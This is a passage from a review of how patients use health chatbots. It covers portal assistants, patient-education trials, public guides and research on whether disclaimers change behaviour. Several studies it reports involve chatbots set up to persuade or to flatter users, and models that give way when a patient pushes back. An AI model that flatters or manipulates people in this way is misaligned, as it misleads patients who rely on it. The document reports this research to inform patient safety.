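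A practical test is whether someone responsible will learn of the patient's decision while there is still time to change it. This follows from two safety properties that Sidiropoulou and colleagues propose: the patient can still undo what the chatbot led them to do, and can get back to a professional who can act. Someone who asks about the wording of a biopsy report the night before an appointment passes the test, as does the woman who phoned about her breathing, but the woman with the red wound and the one with the immunotherapy drug do not.

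The test works only if patients tell their doctors they used a chatbot. Sidiropoulou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 400 people with cancer and their caregivers, in which 24% had used generative AI for information about cancer and 69% of those users had not told a physician. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* gives fear of being judged as one reason for this reluctance, even though the patients it describes treated chatbots' answers as provisional until a professional confirmed them. Sidiropoulou and colleagues suggest that clinicians routinely ask about chatbot use, much as they ask about supplements.

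The distinction helps people less when they have no care to prepare for. Sidiropoulou and colleagues accept that advice to contact the treating team is of little use to a patient who cannot reach one. A person without a regular doctor can still ask a chatbot which pharmacy, nurse line or walk-in clinic to try. That is a better use of it than asking whether to seek care.

### Trying the questions on hard cases

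Knowing which company made a chatbot's model doesn't answer any of the six questions. For example, the assistant in Vanderbilt Health's patient portal runs on a model from OpenAI. When a patient writes to a clinician, the assistant asks for missing details, and the patient can edit the new draft or send the original. The message then goes to the clinical team, and the model's provider keeps none of the patient's information. If the patient typed the same message into ChatGPT, no clinician would see it, and OpenAI's handling of the data would depend on the patient's settings.

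The fact that a tool is in a patient portal does not mean that a clinician checks its answers. Epic's *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026) describes an assistant that gives patients immediate answers drawn from their charts. Because these answers are immediate and personalised, a clinician cannot have read them first. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* quotes Epic's view that using the chart makes the tool more accurate and safer. That may well be true, but patients can learn from it only what information the tool uses, not who checks the tool.

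*Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* (Pennic, 2026) describes another portal chatbot, which comes with same-day virtual primary care. Its users can reach a clinician quickly, but a clinician does not necessarily read their chats. *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records* (Broderick, 2026) reports that health organisations can now link ChatGPT itself to their records, so patients may meet the same brand name at home and at the hospital, which adds to the confusion.

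A booking bot raises a different problem. If a patient types "chest pain" and the bot offers an appointment on Thursday, the patient may take this as a judgement that the pain can wait, when the bot has only matched the words to the cardiology clinic's calendar. Patients can avoid this mistake by asking what the tool may do, because a bot that can only book appointments does not assess urgency. A careful hospital will add a fixed message telling anyone with chest pain to call an ambulance, but patients cannot be sure that theirs has done so.

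"Doctor-reviewed" can describe a chatbot's source material, its rules, a batch of test answers or the reply on the screen. OpenAI's physicians have reviewed hundreds of thousands of example responses, so a company that did the same could truthfully call its chatbot doctor-reviewed even if no doctor read any customer's chat. The phrase is likely to be persuasive, since 73% of all participants in the cancer survey said they would be willing to use AI if a physician had verified it. Patients can ask what the doctor reviewed and whether that included the reply they received.

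A chatbot may also say that it is a doctor. A model can write this because the words fit the conversation, for example after a user asks it to play a doctor. A company might also instruct it to, although some US states now forbid this. A patient can ask for a name and licence number and look them up in the public register. The chatbot could have given a real doctor's details, so the patient should then phone the practice on a number found outside the chat and ask whether that doctor is in the chat.

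In *Beyond the Waiting Room*, Li, Gross and colleagues recruited 33 patients at a walk-in clinic in Toronto in 2023 and told them all that a fully automated chatbot would take their history before they saw the doctor. GPT-4 wrote the replies for 16 of them. For the other 17, one of two people with medical training typed the replies, following the same list of 15 questions. Even in the GPT-4 group, a person copied each message between the patient and GPT-4 to protect the patients' privacy.

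The two groups' ratings of the conversation did not differ significantly, although a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small. The human typists asked roughly three extra questions per patient, compared with 0.4 for GPT-4, but this did not reveal that they were human. One patient who was writing to a clinician said afterwards, "I know it's an AI".

The patients' beliefs affected what they wrote. One patient in the clinician group kept the answers short, and thought this might have been to avoid giving a chatbot too much detail. Other patients valued being able to disclose sensitive things without a person watching, although a person read every message in both groups. The bot introduced itself as a "physician assistant bot". In North America a physician assistant is a licensed clinician, but this bot was instructed not to give medical advice, and some patients still expected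 a diagnosis.

Asking the right questions would not have helped these patients, because the researchers had deliberately given them a false answer to the most important one. An ethics board had approved the study, and the patients saw a doctor soon afterwards. But if a clinic or company misinforms patients about who reads a chat, patients cannot tell from the conversation.

### Whether patients should carry this burden

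One could reasonably object that sick people should not have to investigate software. They rely on regulators and pharmacists to check their tablets, and could expect similar checks on chatbots. Tilton, Caplan and Cole (2025), in *Generative AI in consumer health*, argue that developers must design models to recognise warning symptoms, escalate when necessary and avoid false certainty. Scherenberg points out that patients can check an answer only if the designers have provided sources and made uncertainty visible. Drawing on older research on digital tools, she also suspects that people who can write precise prompts and compare sources will benefit most, which would leave those with the least education at greatest risk.

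Much of this objection is right. The provider already knows who reads the chats, who is responsible, what the tool may do, what happens in an emergency and where the data goes. It could put this on the first screen in five short sentences, and it would be unreasonable to expect millions of patients to work it out separately. Sidiropoulou and colleagues similarly say that getting patients back to care "needs an owner, not merely a disclaimer".

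Labels and better design are not enough, because people use tools for purposes that the label excludes. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of the Australians who used ChatGPT for health had asked something that would usually need clinical advice, such as a diagnosis. A company could make its chatbot refuse such questions or tell everyone who asks them to go to hospital, but then patients would lose useful answers and learn to ignore its warnings.

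Only the patient knows some of the relevant facts. A well-designed chatbot would ask someone with a fever whether they were having cancer treatment, and regulators could reasonably require it to. But the patient still has to answer truthfully, mention anything relevant the chatbot didn't ask about, and decide whether to call for help. If providers answered the other questions plainly, patients would mainly have to learn to give the chatbot the facts about themselves that it lacks, and to notice when they are about to act on its answer without telling anyone.

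## How patients have been taught and what they learned

Few researchers have tested lessons about health chatbots, and most of the lessons tested were short. The first randomised trial of a lesson on asking ChatGPT health questions took place at the University of Sydney in late 2024. Julie Ayre and colleagues published it a year later as *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*.

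### The Sydney trial

The idea came from a member of the public who had helped the same laboratory with an earlier study of ChatGPT. Six community members then co-designed the lesson with the researchers. They differed in age, cultural background and familiarity with ChatGPT, and came from cities and rural areas. In four online meetings between November 2023 and May 2024, they refined the main messages, commented on drafts and helped devise the questions used to measure the results. They met a fifth time to discuss what the results meant.

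The researchers made two versions of the lesson, an animation of 3 minutes 40 seconds with a voice-over and captions, and a set of seven images that viewers could swipe through, as on Instagram. Both explained what ChatGPT is and where it can go wrong, and both encouraged people to distinguish general questions from personal ones. "What is gout?" counted as lower risk than "Should my uncle use corticosteroids to treat gout?", because the second answer depends on the uncle and would normally need a clinician.

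The researchers recruited Australian adults from an online panel. All had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and none had a university education. Their average age was 47, and about two-fifths had not asked ChatGPT a health question in that time. The researchers randomly assigned 619 people to the animation, the images or a government page on healthy eating, which served as the control. They excluded 27 who failed checks for fraudulent answers, leaving 592.

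Participants then read seven scenarios and rated each from 1 (definitely avoid asking ChatGPT) to 5 (definitely try). The three higher-risk scenarios were asking for advice about a specific treatment, asking what a blood test result meant, and asking whether symptoms called for a doctor.

| | Animation (191 people) | Images (203) | Healthy-eating page (198) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
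| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The animation lowered the intention to ask higher-risk questions by 0.70 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect for a lesson of under four minutes. The images lowered it by 0.43 points. Trust in ChatGPT also fell, but neither version changed the intention to ask lower-risk questions, such as what gout is. A blanket warning might have discouraged both kinds of question.

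The animation also seems to have had the most effect on people who already trusted ChatGPT. In the other two groups, people with high initial trust were keener to ask higher-risk questions than those with low trust. The researchers reported no such gap in the animation group.

The animation may have worked better partly because its viewers had to stay on the page until it finished, while people who saw the images could move on after 60 seconds.

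### From intentions to behaviour

Participants answered the questions minutes after the lesson, on a scale from "avoid" to "try". The images had just shown them examples of questions to try or avoid, so attentive participants could tell which answers the researchers hoped for. The knowledge questions also repeated the lesson's main messages. A score of 4.13 shows that viewers remembered these messages, but not that they could spot a bad answer. Ayre and colleagues found no validated test, so they wrote their own. They caution that intentions often do not lead to behaviour.

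Participants also never saw a chatbot's reply, so the trial did not measure reliance. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT whether to see a doctor avoids false reassurance but also misses correct advice to go to hospital. The researchers did not ask what people would do instead.

The setting was also favourable, because panel members earn rewards for taking part and had to stay on the page. On social media, the same animation would compete with a lot of livelier material about ChatGPT. The researchers suggest shorter videos and humour for social media, and longer videos for places such as primary care clinics, where people are already waiting.

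### Taking the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built an online tutorial in which the learner plays a language model in training. Players first predict the next piece of text, then learn to answer questions by imitating sample answers, and finally choose between two acceptable replies according to which one the graders prefer. A penalty score rises when a player picks a wrong answer, and short explanations cover topics such as why models make things up. Some examples deal with persuasion, including how a model can use emotional appeals.

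The researchers analysed results from 274 adults in the United States, of whom 141 played the tutorial and 133 watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot set up to influence them. It asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money without stating a cause, or recommended hotels, some of them marked as "featured".

People who played the tutorial rated their AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, against 51.4 for those who watched the video. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale after the tutorial and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the video. But the odds of being persuaded by the chatbot were 42% lower after the tutorial than after the video. If the chatbot had persuaded half of the video group, for example, it would have persuaded about 37% of the tutorial group. This estimate is imprecise,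 and the data are compatible with anything from a 66% reduction in the odds to almost none.

The two groups lost a similar amount of trust but behaved differently, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the tutorial's effect. The literacy scores add little evidence because participants rated their own literacy.

None of this was about health, and a lower rate of persuasion is not always an improvement. Refusing a swindler is sensible, but refusing a charity cannot be scored as a mistake. In medicine, a chatbot may be trying to persuade someone to have a suspicious mole examined. Among the people whom the chatbot persuaded, Fan and colleagues saw a hint that the tutorial made people more discerning. Those who had played it gave more on average to the charity than the video group did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). These subgroups were small,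 however, and an experiment on health would need to include both good and bad advice.

The tutorial is related to inoculation, which prepares people for misinformation by showing them weakened examples, but the tutorial teaches people about the source of the messages instead of the messages themselves.

### Lessons that changed what people did

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* describes a two-hour workshop at a French school for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils discussed common faults in chatbot answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a question would get a useful reply, tried it, and revised it. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers supplied a suggested question for each problem but left important information out of half of them without telling the pupils.

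Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete questions, compared with 66.7% for pupils who had not. When they used an incomplete question, they asked the chatbot a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. They also judged more accurately whether its replies were correct. They accepted complete questions almost as often as the other pupils, but the study was too small to show whether the workshop had made them more selective or just more reluctant to accept any question.

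Many participants in the Oxford symptom trial needed to ask follow-up questions, so a version of the workshop for patients would be worth testing. But the school assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The final sample was 116. The test came two days after the lesson, and nobody knows how long the habit of asking follow-up questions lasts.

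Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people to rank items by their importance for survival, first alone and then with a chatbot. They then trained participants either in general prompting or in avoiding sycophancy. After the training, the chatbot copied fewer of the participants' mistakes and gave better advice, but some errors in their messages still carried over into its replies. The researchers conclude that training alone may not be enough and that the systems themselves need to change.

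*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of real health conversations, which took place in China in March 2025. The trial recruited 2,113 people in 11 provinces who needed a health consultation or were willing to try one with a chatbot. Half prepared with short videos, mostly about how to start and end a conversation, manage the time and steer the discussion towards their own concerns. The other half prepared without the videos. Everyone then consulted the same chatbot about their own recent or current illnesses.

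Assessors who did not know which patients had seen the videos read the conversations and scored how well each patient understood their health needs. The average was 2.95 out of 5 with the videos and 2.34 without. Patients' ratings of their own understanding hardly differed, at 3.79 and 3.72. As in the French school, the lesson changed what people did more than how they rated themselves. Patients who had seen the videos still overrated their understanding, but by less than the others.

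The result may not transfer to ChatGPT, because the researchers had built their chatbot to recognise requests that the videos taught people to make. The effect therefore came from the lesson and the chatbot together. The researchers could not check whether people had watched the videos. They scored the conversations but did not check whether patients went to the right place for care.

None of these trials taught people to distinguish a chatbot that a clinician supervises from one that nobody checks. In China, the consent process told participants not to manage a disease on the chatbot's advice without a clinician, but the videos taught them how to talk to it. The Sydney lesson covered only ChatGPT. A participant could do well in any of these studies and still assume that a doctor had read every reply in their hospital's app.

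### A workshop on mental health

Patients may also disagree about what a chatbot's role should be. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop in the United States with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino people aged 18 to 24. Participants tried conversations with AI, talked about their own experiences and sketched the chatbots they would like.

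Participants found that ordinary chatbots treated problems such as parental pressure or the strains of immigration as typical troubles of young adulthood. Many of their designs had the chatbot begin by asking about ethnicity and family life instead of guessing. They seldom discussed what might happen to these personal details. They also wanted a chatbot to state at the start what kinds of support it could provide, but disagreed on how it should fit in with professional mental health care.

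The researchers used the workshop to find out what to teach and did not measure learning. Its thirteen participants cannot represent young adults in general. But Jeon and colleagues point out that most AI lessons train people to judge one answer at a time, so someone who can recognise a harmful sentence may still not notice that they are turning to the chatbot more each week. They also warn that simply discouraging young people could make them more secretive about using chatbots, which many already hide from the people around them.

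### What the current guides tell patients

Most patients will never attend a workshop, but they may come across a leaflet or an article. *Using AI to better understand health information*, a one-page guide from Australia's government-funded health advice service, Healthdirect, offers five questions that patients can copy, including "Explain this in simple language" and a request for questions to ask the doctor. It was last reviewed in August 2026. *AI 101 for health questions*, a longer American handout from Dewey Labs, explains how models predict text, search the web and draw on selected documents. Dewey Labs builds AI systems for experts and publishers.

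The two guides are more permissive than the Sydney lesson. Healthdirect suggests describing symptoms and asking for possible causes, although it tells people not to rely on AI to diagnose them or judge how serious their symptoms are. Lin, whose blog for family doctors recommended the Dewey handout, counts summarising test results as low stakes, while the Sydney researchers classed interpreting a blood test as higher risk. Both positions are defensible, because putting a report into plain words is safer than deciding what it means for a particular patient. But a person who pastes in a low haemoglobin result is likely to get both a summary and an interpretation in the same reply.

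Dewey Labs gives the most useful advice on how to phrase questions. Its handout recommends asking for the ten most likely causes of a rash instead of "I think this rash is chickenpox, is it?", which invites the model to agree. It also suggests pushing back on the first answer, which needs some care because, as the handout warns, models tend to give way under pressure. A model may change its answer just because a patient writes "I don't think that's right." Asking what the answer might have left out is less likely to cause this.

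*5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press article, tells readers to skip AI if they have chest pain, shortness of breath or a severe headache. This is the most important instruction in any of the guides, and it applies however good the models become. Perrone also passes on a tip from Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, who sometimes asks two chatbots and feels more secure when they agree. Disagreement is a useful reason to stop and ask someone, but agreement is weaker evidence because two models trained on much the same text may share a mistake, and both will miss a fact the patient left out.

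Several guides give conflicting advice about personal details. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that supports the FDA, recommends that people tell a chatbot their age, sex and existing conditions but avoid sharing sensitive information. The American Medical Association, in its handout *What to know about AI in health* (2026), tells readers never to enter personal, private information. A woman on chemotherapy who followed this strictly would ask about a fever without mentioning the chemotherapy, and could get advice that was dangerous for her. Healthdirect does better by naming things to leave out, such as a home address and Medicare number. A clearer rule would be to give the medical facts that affect the answer and leave out anything that identifies the person. This would reduce the privacy risk but not remove it, since the person's account may identify them.

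These guides say almost nothing about whether a clinician supervises the chatbot. Perrone comes closest when he quotes Lloyd Minor, the dean of Stanford's medical school, on how uploading a medical chart differs from handing it to a new doctor, but Minor was talking about privacy. Dewey Labs mentions tools that work from a patient's full records in a protected setting, without saying whether a clinician reads the replies. The American Medical Association doesn't distinguish between kinds of AI, so its advice not to rely on AI when sick or hurt would apply equally to ChatGPT and to a clinic's agent that sends only messages a nurse has approved. A patient could reasonably conclude that the nurse-approved message deserves no more confidence than a reply from ChatGPT.

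### How lessons go out of date

The Sydney researchers wrote their lesson for the ChatGPT of early 2024. They judged that its messages still held when they recruited participants that November and December, but noted that ChatGPT could by then draw on real sources. Later guides have gone out of date even faster. In March 2026, Perrone reported that OpenAI kept health information separate from other data, but OpenAI dropped its separate health space in July. The American Medical Association told patients the same month that AI cannot know their medical history, two months after OpenAI had introduced a product that reads medical records. Healthdirect makes a similar statement, which is closer to the truth in Australia because OpenAI connects to the records of American providers.

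Outdated lessons can make patients too trusting or too wary. Patients who believe that health chats are kept separate may reveal more than they intend. Patients who have been taught that chatbots cannot judge urgency may ignore one that correctly tells them to go to hospital. The best models now miss about 2% of serious cases in one outside benchmark. Patients who have seen a chatbot recognise an emergency may also stop believing the rest of a leaflet that says chatbots can't.

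Newer models have done well on written cases, but those results do not yet justify moving the Sydney line between safe and risky questions. Nobody has repeated the Oxford trial to find out whether people make better decisions with the newer models. Until someone does, the line is a reasonable precaution, but a lesson should describe it as a precaution and give its date.

Some of what the guides teach applies to any chatbot. A chatbot will not know about a patient's chemotherapy unless the patient mentions it or a connected record includes it. A fluent answer can be wrong. A public chatbot cannot send anyone to check on a patient, and a patient with chest pain needs an ambulance whatever the chatbot replies. Other parts, such as lists of permitted questions, instructions for privacy menus, and prices, need a review date and someone to review them. Ayre and colleagues would like future lessons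 to cover other AI tools and help people choose between them, which would also make the lessons less dependent on one product.

### Low literacy and other languages

The Sydney team designed its materials for people who find health information hard to read. They used everyday words and informative headings, and aimed for text that a pupil in the eighth year of school could follow. The images were written slightly below that level and the animation's script slightly above it. The researchers found no sign that the effect on higher-risk questions differed between people with limited health literacy and everyone else. But only 103 participants, spread over three groups, had limited health literacy, so the trial could easily have missed a difference. Only 28 of the 592 participants spoke a language other than English at home. The same team had earlier found that people from such households were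 more likely to ask ChatGPT about their health, so the trial included few of those who may need the lesson most.

The Chinese trial included people whom an English-language online panel would not reach. About 59% lived in rural areas. In a pilot, 12 of 20 patients preferred speaking to the chatbot over typing, so the researchers added speech recognition covering more than 200 dialects. Older people had told them that they did not know how to begin a conversation and worried about giving the wrong information, so the team made a video on how to start. The videos were at most 30 seconds long.

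People aged 40 and over gained twice as much from the videos as younger people (0.76 points against 0.38). Rural participants gained less than urban ones (0.53 against 0.73). Li and colleagues suggest that rural participants may have engaged less with the videos, and propose adding in-person teaching. That seems sensible, because patients who have trouble using a phone will also have trouble with lessons delivered on one.

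A translated leaflet also has to name a service that works in the reader's language, because a referral to a telephone nurse is of little use to someone who doesn't share a language with the nurse.

### Who should teach

Clive Flashman argues for a larger NHS role in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (2026), written for the UK organisation Patient Safety Learning. At the organisation's workshops in October 2026, participants described patients who use chatbots to ask about symptoms, write complaints and criticise their treatment plans. Flashman accepts that teaching people to use commercial AI is not the NHS's role and that it has no obvious mandate for it. But he thinks the public needs to learn how, because patients are using the tools anyway and the Oxford trial found that much of the trouble lay in the conversation between people and chatbots.

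The Oxford trial supports his diagnosis, but its participants had no lesson, so it cannot show that teaching would help. The NHS would also have to avoid appearing to recommend a product. Flashman recalls Care.data, an NHS programme to join up patients' records, which closed in 2016 after up to 1.5 million people had registered to opt out. After that, the NHS would be taking a risk if it seemed to encourage people to paste their records into an American company's app. Healthdirect offers one way to avoid this. It names no brand, explains what information to leave out, and gives the number of a 24-hour nurse helpline.

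Clinicians can teach from the patient's own case, which a leaflet cannot do. The Armstrong Institute at Johns Hopkins recommends training patients and their caregivers, training clinicians, and training both groups together. If a patient brings a printed chat about a knee, the doctor can point out that the chatbot never asked about a fall, and the patient learns what to mention next time. But showing even the Sydney animation would take more than a third of a ten-minute appointment. Clinics could show it in the waiting room and leave the doctor to ask whether the patient has used a chatbot.

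Schools can give a two-hour workshop, as the French researchers did, but they reach people long before most of them are seriously ill. Libraries see more older people, and their staff already help visitors with computers, although none of these trials took place in a library. AI companies could show people a lesson when they ask a health question. But these companies gain when people use their products more, so they have little reason to teach customers when to stop using a chatbot. Dewey Labs has less of a conflict of interest than most because it does not sell a public chatbot, though it does advise readers to pay for a subscription.

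Some organisations are trying to agree on the content first. The University of Birmingham's *World-first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots* describes a guide that researchers from more than 20 institutions are writing with members of the public. The Patient Information Forum's *A UK Framework for Safer AI-Generated Health Information*, a letter from 115 British health charities and other organisations, calls for a UK-wide framework, which would put more of the work on those who produce the information. Short warnings inside the product are another option, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) examines how risk messages affect people's trust in chatbots for health information.

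Only the hospital knows who checks the replies in its app, so no outside body can teach patients this. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety AI Considerations for Patients* (2024) called for patients to learn how generative AI would assist their clinicians. A hospital could explain who checks the replies when it first gives a patient access, with a sentence such as "A nurse reads these messages on weekdays, but not before you do". It could then ask the patient who would see a message sent on a Saturday night, and explain again if the answer was wrong.

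## Whether warnings about AI errors change what patients do

Companies commonly print a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" under the chat box. The idea is that patients who know a chatbot can be wrong will be more careful with it. For this to work, six things have to be true:

1. The patient notices the warning.
2. The patient understands it.
3. The patient then trusts the chatbot less.
4. Lower trust makes the patient rely on it less.
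5. The patient relies on it less where its advice is wrong.
6. The patient has something better to turn to.

Small losses at each step add up. Suppose 100 patients read a wrong answer with a warning beside it, and four-fifths of those remaining get through each step. Eighty notice the warning, 64 understand it, 51 trust the chatbot less, 41 become more cautious about relying on it, 33 reject this particular answer, and 26 end up with better advice. The four-fifths figure is invented, and the evidence suggests it is too high for several of the steps. A warning could also work without lowering trust, by reminding the patient to check something, but most research has focused on trust.

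### Whether there is a warning to notice

Few answers from recent models contain a medical disclaimer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, 2025) collected 500 medical questions that people commonly look up online and asked 17 language models each question three times. They counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

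The decline was less smooth than these averages suggest. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022, and most of the 2024 average came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers. Disclaimers were also rare where a mistake could do the most harm. Across all years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about the safety of medicines. The researchers sent their questions directly to the models rather than through the companies' apps, so they did not count the permanent disclaimer under the chat box, which may now be the only one many patients see.

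Current models usually advise people to see a professional, and less often include a disclaimer that they are not doctors. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on 19 mental health cases, each written as a clinician, a relative or the patient might describe it. Of the answers to relatives and patients, 95% advised consulting a professional, and 14% contained a statement that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to advise. Twenty-one of the models used such a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus used one in 91%. In answers to patients, the disclaimer rate was 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2% for Claude Fable 5 and 40% for Grok 4.6.

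Both teams tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, while Flathers and colleagues found them in 12% of its answers to patients. The two teams must have asked or counted differently, so the 14% does not show that disclaimers have returned since 2025. Flathers and colleagues used a language model to classify the answers. In a sample that people checked, the classifier found advice to see a professional in 85% of answers and the people found it in 74%, so the 95% may be somewhat high.

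Advice to see a professional is more useful than a disclaimer in one respect, because it gives patients somewhere to go. But if nearly every answer includes it, they cannot use it to tell an urgent problem from a trivial one. In a sense, experience has taught the 70-year-old man with anaemia to dismiss "see your doctor" as a routine chatbot phrase.

Outsiders cannot tell why companies dropped the disclaimers. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studied how lay people rate AI's medical answers, suggests that companies may want to win more trust as they compete for users. Better models may also be part of the reason. When Sharma and colleagues tested models on medical images, the more accurate ones tended to include fewer disclaimers, although newer models could simply be both more accurate and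 less likely to include them.

Some warnings are hard to find. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* carries a Guardian investigation of the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. A disclaimer appeared only if people clicked "Show more", and it was below all the extra text in a smaller, lighter font. Google did not deny this but said the summaries themselves often mention seeking medical attention when appropriate.

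Most people remember a notice they have to get past before a chat starts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw a notice before a chat about public policy. Of those who saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, 97.8% remembered it. Of those who saw a notice that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, 79.1% remembered that. But 29.5% of people who had seen no label said they had seen one, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses. The AI label added little, because 98% of the people without it knew they were talking to a chatbot.

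In an exploratory survey of 52 people, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that a disclaimer's position and prominence made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. Some took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty.

### What longer warnings do to trust

The most direct test in health is *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, by Jiawei Zhou and colleagues, which randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group of 116 saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of a chat window. The other four groups, 384 people in all, first worked through a set of cards. Each card named a risk, gave an example of a health conversation that went wrong and explained the problem with the reply.

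Two of the four sets of cards used a general list of AI risks, and the other two used a list that researchers had drawn up for public health. One set of each kind also included cards on how the models work, explaining for example that they generate text by probability and that their sources are hard to trace. All 500 participants then viewed the same five scripted conversations, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and answered questions about their attitudes.

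Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the standard disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. People who read the cards thought less of chatbots' competence and honesty, and were less willing to depend on a chatbot, share information with it or follow its advice. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones, even though all the cards used health examples. Explaining how the models work made no significant difference (p = 0.07), though a small effect is possible.

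These results support the idea that a warning lowers trust if it is long enough. But a patient with a question about a rash will not sit through a set of cards that each stay on the screen for at least five seconds. The researchers did not reveal the purpose of the study, but people who have just read about a series of AI failures may guess which answers are expected. Because the comparison group also saw a disclaimer, the study cannot show whether the standard disclaimer has any effect.

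Participants' written comments show that they understood only part of the message. Several already knew that chatbots make mistakes, but one had not known "how convincingly it could be presented as facts". Others drew conclusions the cards did not support, including one person who thought an example about privacy showed an AI retrieving a real patient's records. Some accepted the risks but thought they applied to other people, and one suggested the bad examples did not match their own experience because they paid for ChatGPT.

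The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.97 out of 5 with the standard disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards, not a significant difference. The effect depended on what people already knew about AI, which the researchers measured with two factual questions. Among those who saw only the standard disclaimer, the people who knew least trusted chatbots most and were most confident that they could judge when to use one. The cards lowered both ratings in this group, bringing them closer to those of better-informed people. Confidence rose only among people who already understood AI, and it fell among those who prefer to avoid analytical thinking.

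Zhou and colleagues tested many such combinations, so some of these patterns may be due to chance. The link between knowledge and confidence is the strongest (p = 0.001) and would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. A fall in confidence may even be an improvement, because people who know little about AI but are sure of their judgement have good reason to become less sure. The study cannot show whether it was, because participants never had to decide whether to act on a right or wrong answer.

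### Lower trust without less influence

Researchers who measured both trust and influence have found that people's trust in a chatbot is easier to change than its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable. Some participants saw no banner above the chat. Others saw a statement that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

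The plain statement had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less, think it less objective and say they were less likely to use it again. But people who saw these warnings were no more willing to apologise or make amends than people who saw no banner, and they were not significantly less convinced that they had been in the right.

The contrast is partly due to the threshold for statistical significance. The longest warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, which was significant, and lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, which was not. So the warnings may have had a small effect on that belief. The result for making amends is clearer, because none of the banners had more than a tiny effect on it. However, the study measured what people said they would do, and it concerned personal quarrels.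 Sycophancy affects medical answers too, so a similar problem could arise there.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, compared a bare disclaimer with an explanation, given beforehand, of how AI can mislead. Their two experiments had 1,223 American participants. Most read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, which argued that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone, and then rated their agreement with statements about the economy. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had read a harmless article.

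In the first experiment, one group saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the misleading article. Before the article, another group read a 174-word explanation of how AI systems absorb human biases and sometimes produce false claims. The disclaimer changed neither trust in AI nor the article's influence. The explanation lowered trust, but the article swayed these readers about as much as it swayed people who got no warning.

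In the second experiment, the researchers used a longer explanation that mentioned invented experts, statistics and quotations, all of which appeared in the new article. Trust fell again, but the reduction in the article's influence was not significant (0.25 standard deviations, p = 0.07). A 77-word correction after the article, which stated that some of its arguments were misleading and listed criticisms of the theory, significantly reduced its influence (0.36 standard deviations), but did not do significantly better than the explanation. Only the people who received both had ratings statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had not read the misleading claims.

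Spearing and colleagues suspect that readers had become wary of AI but did not know enough economics to find the flaws. Patients are often in the same position with medicine. A correction can supply the missing knowledge, but someone has to notice the error first. A company cannot correct a chatbot's mistakes as they happen, because software that could identify a mistake could have avoided it. In practice, the correction usually has to come from a doctor or pharmacist after the patient asks. The experiments used an article on economics instead of a medical conversation, partly because the researchers did not want to expose people to harmful health claims.

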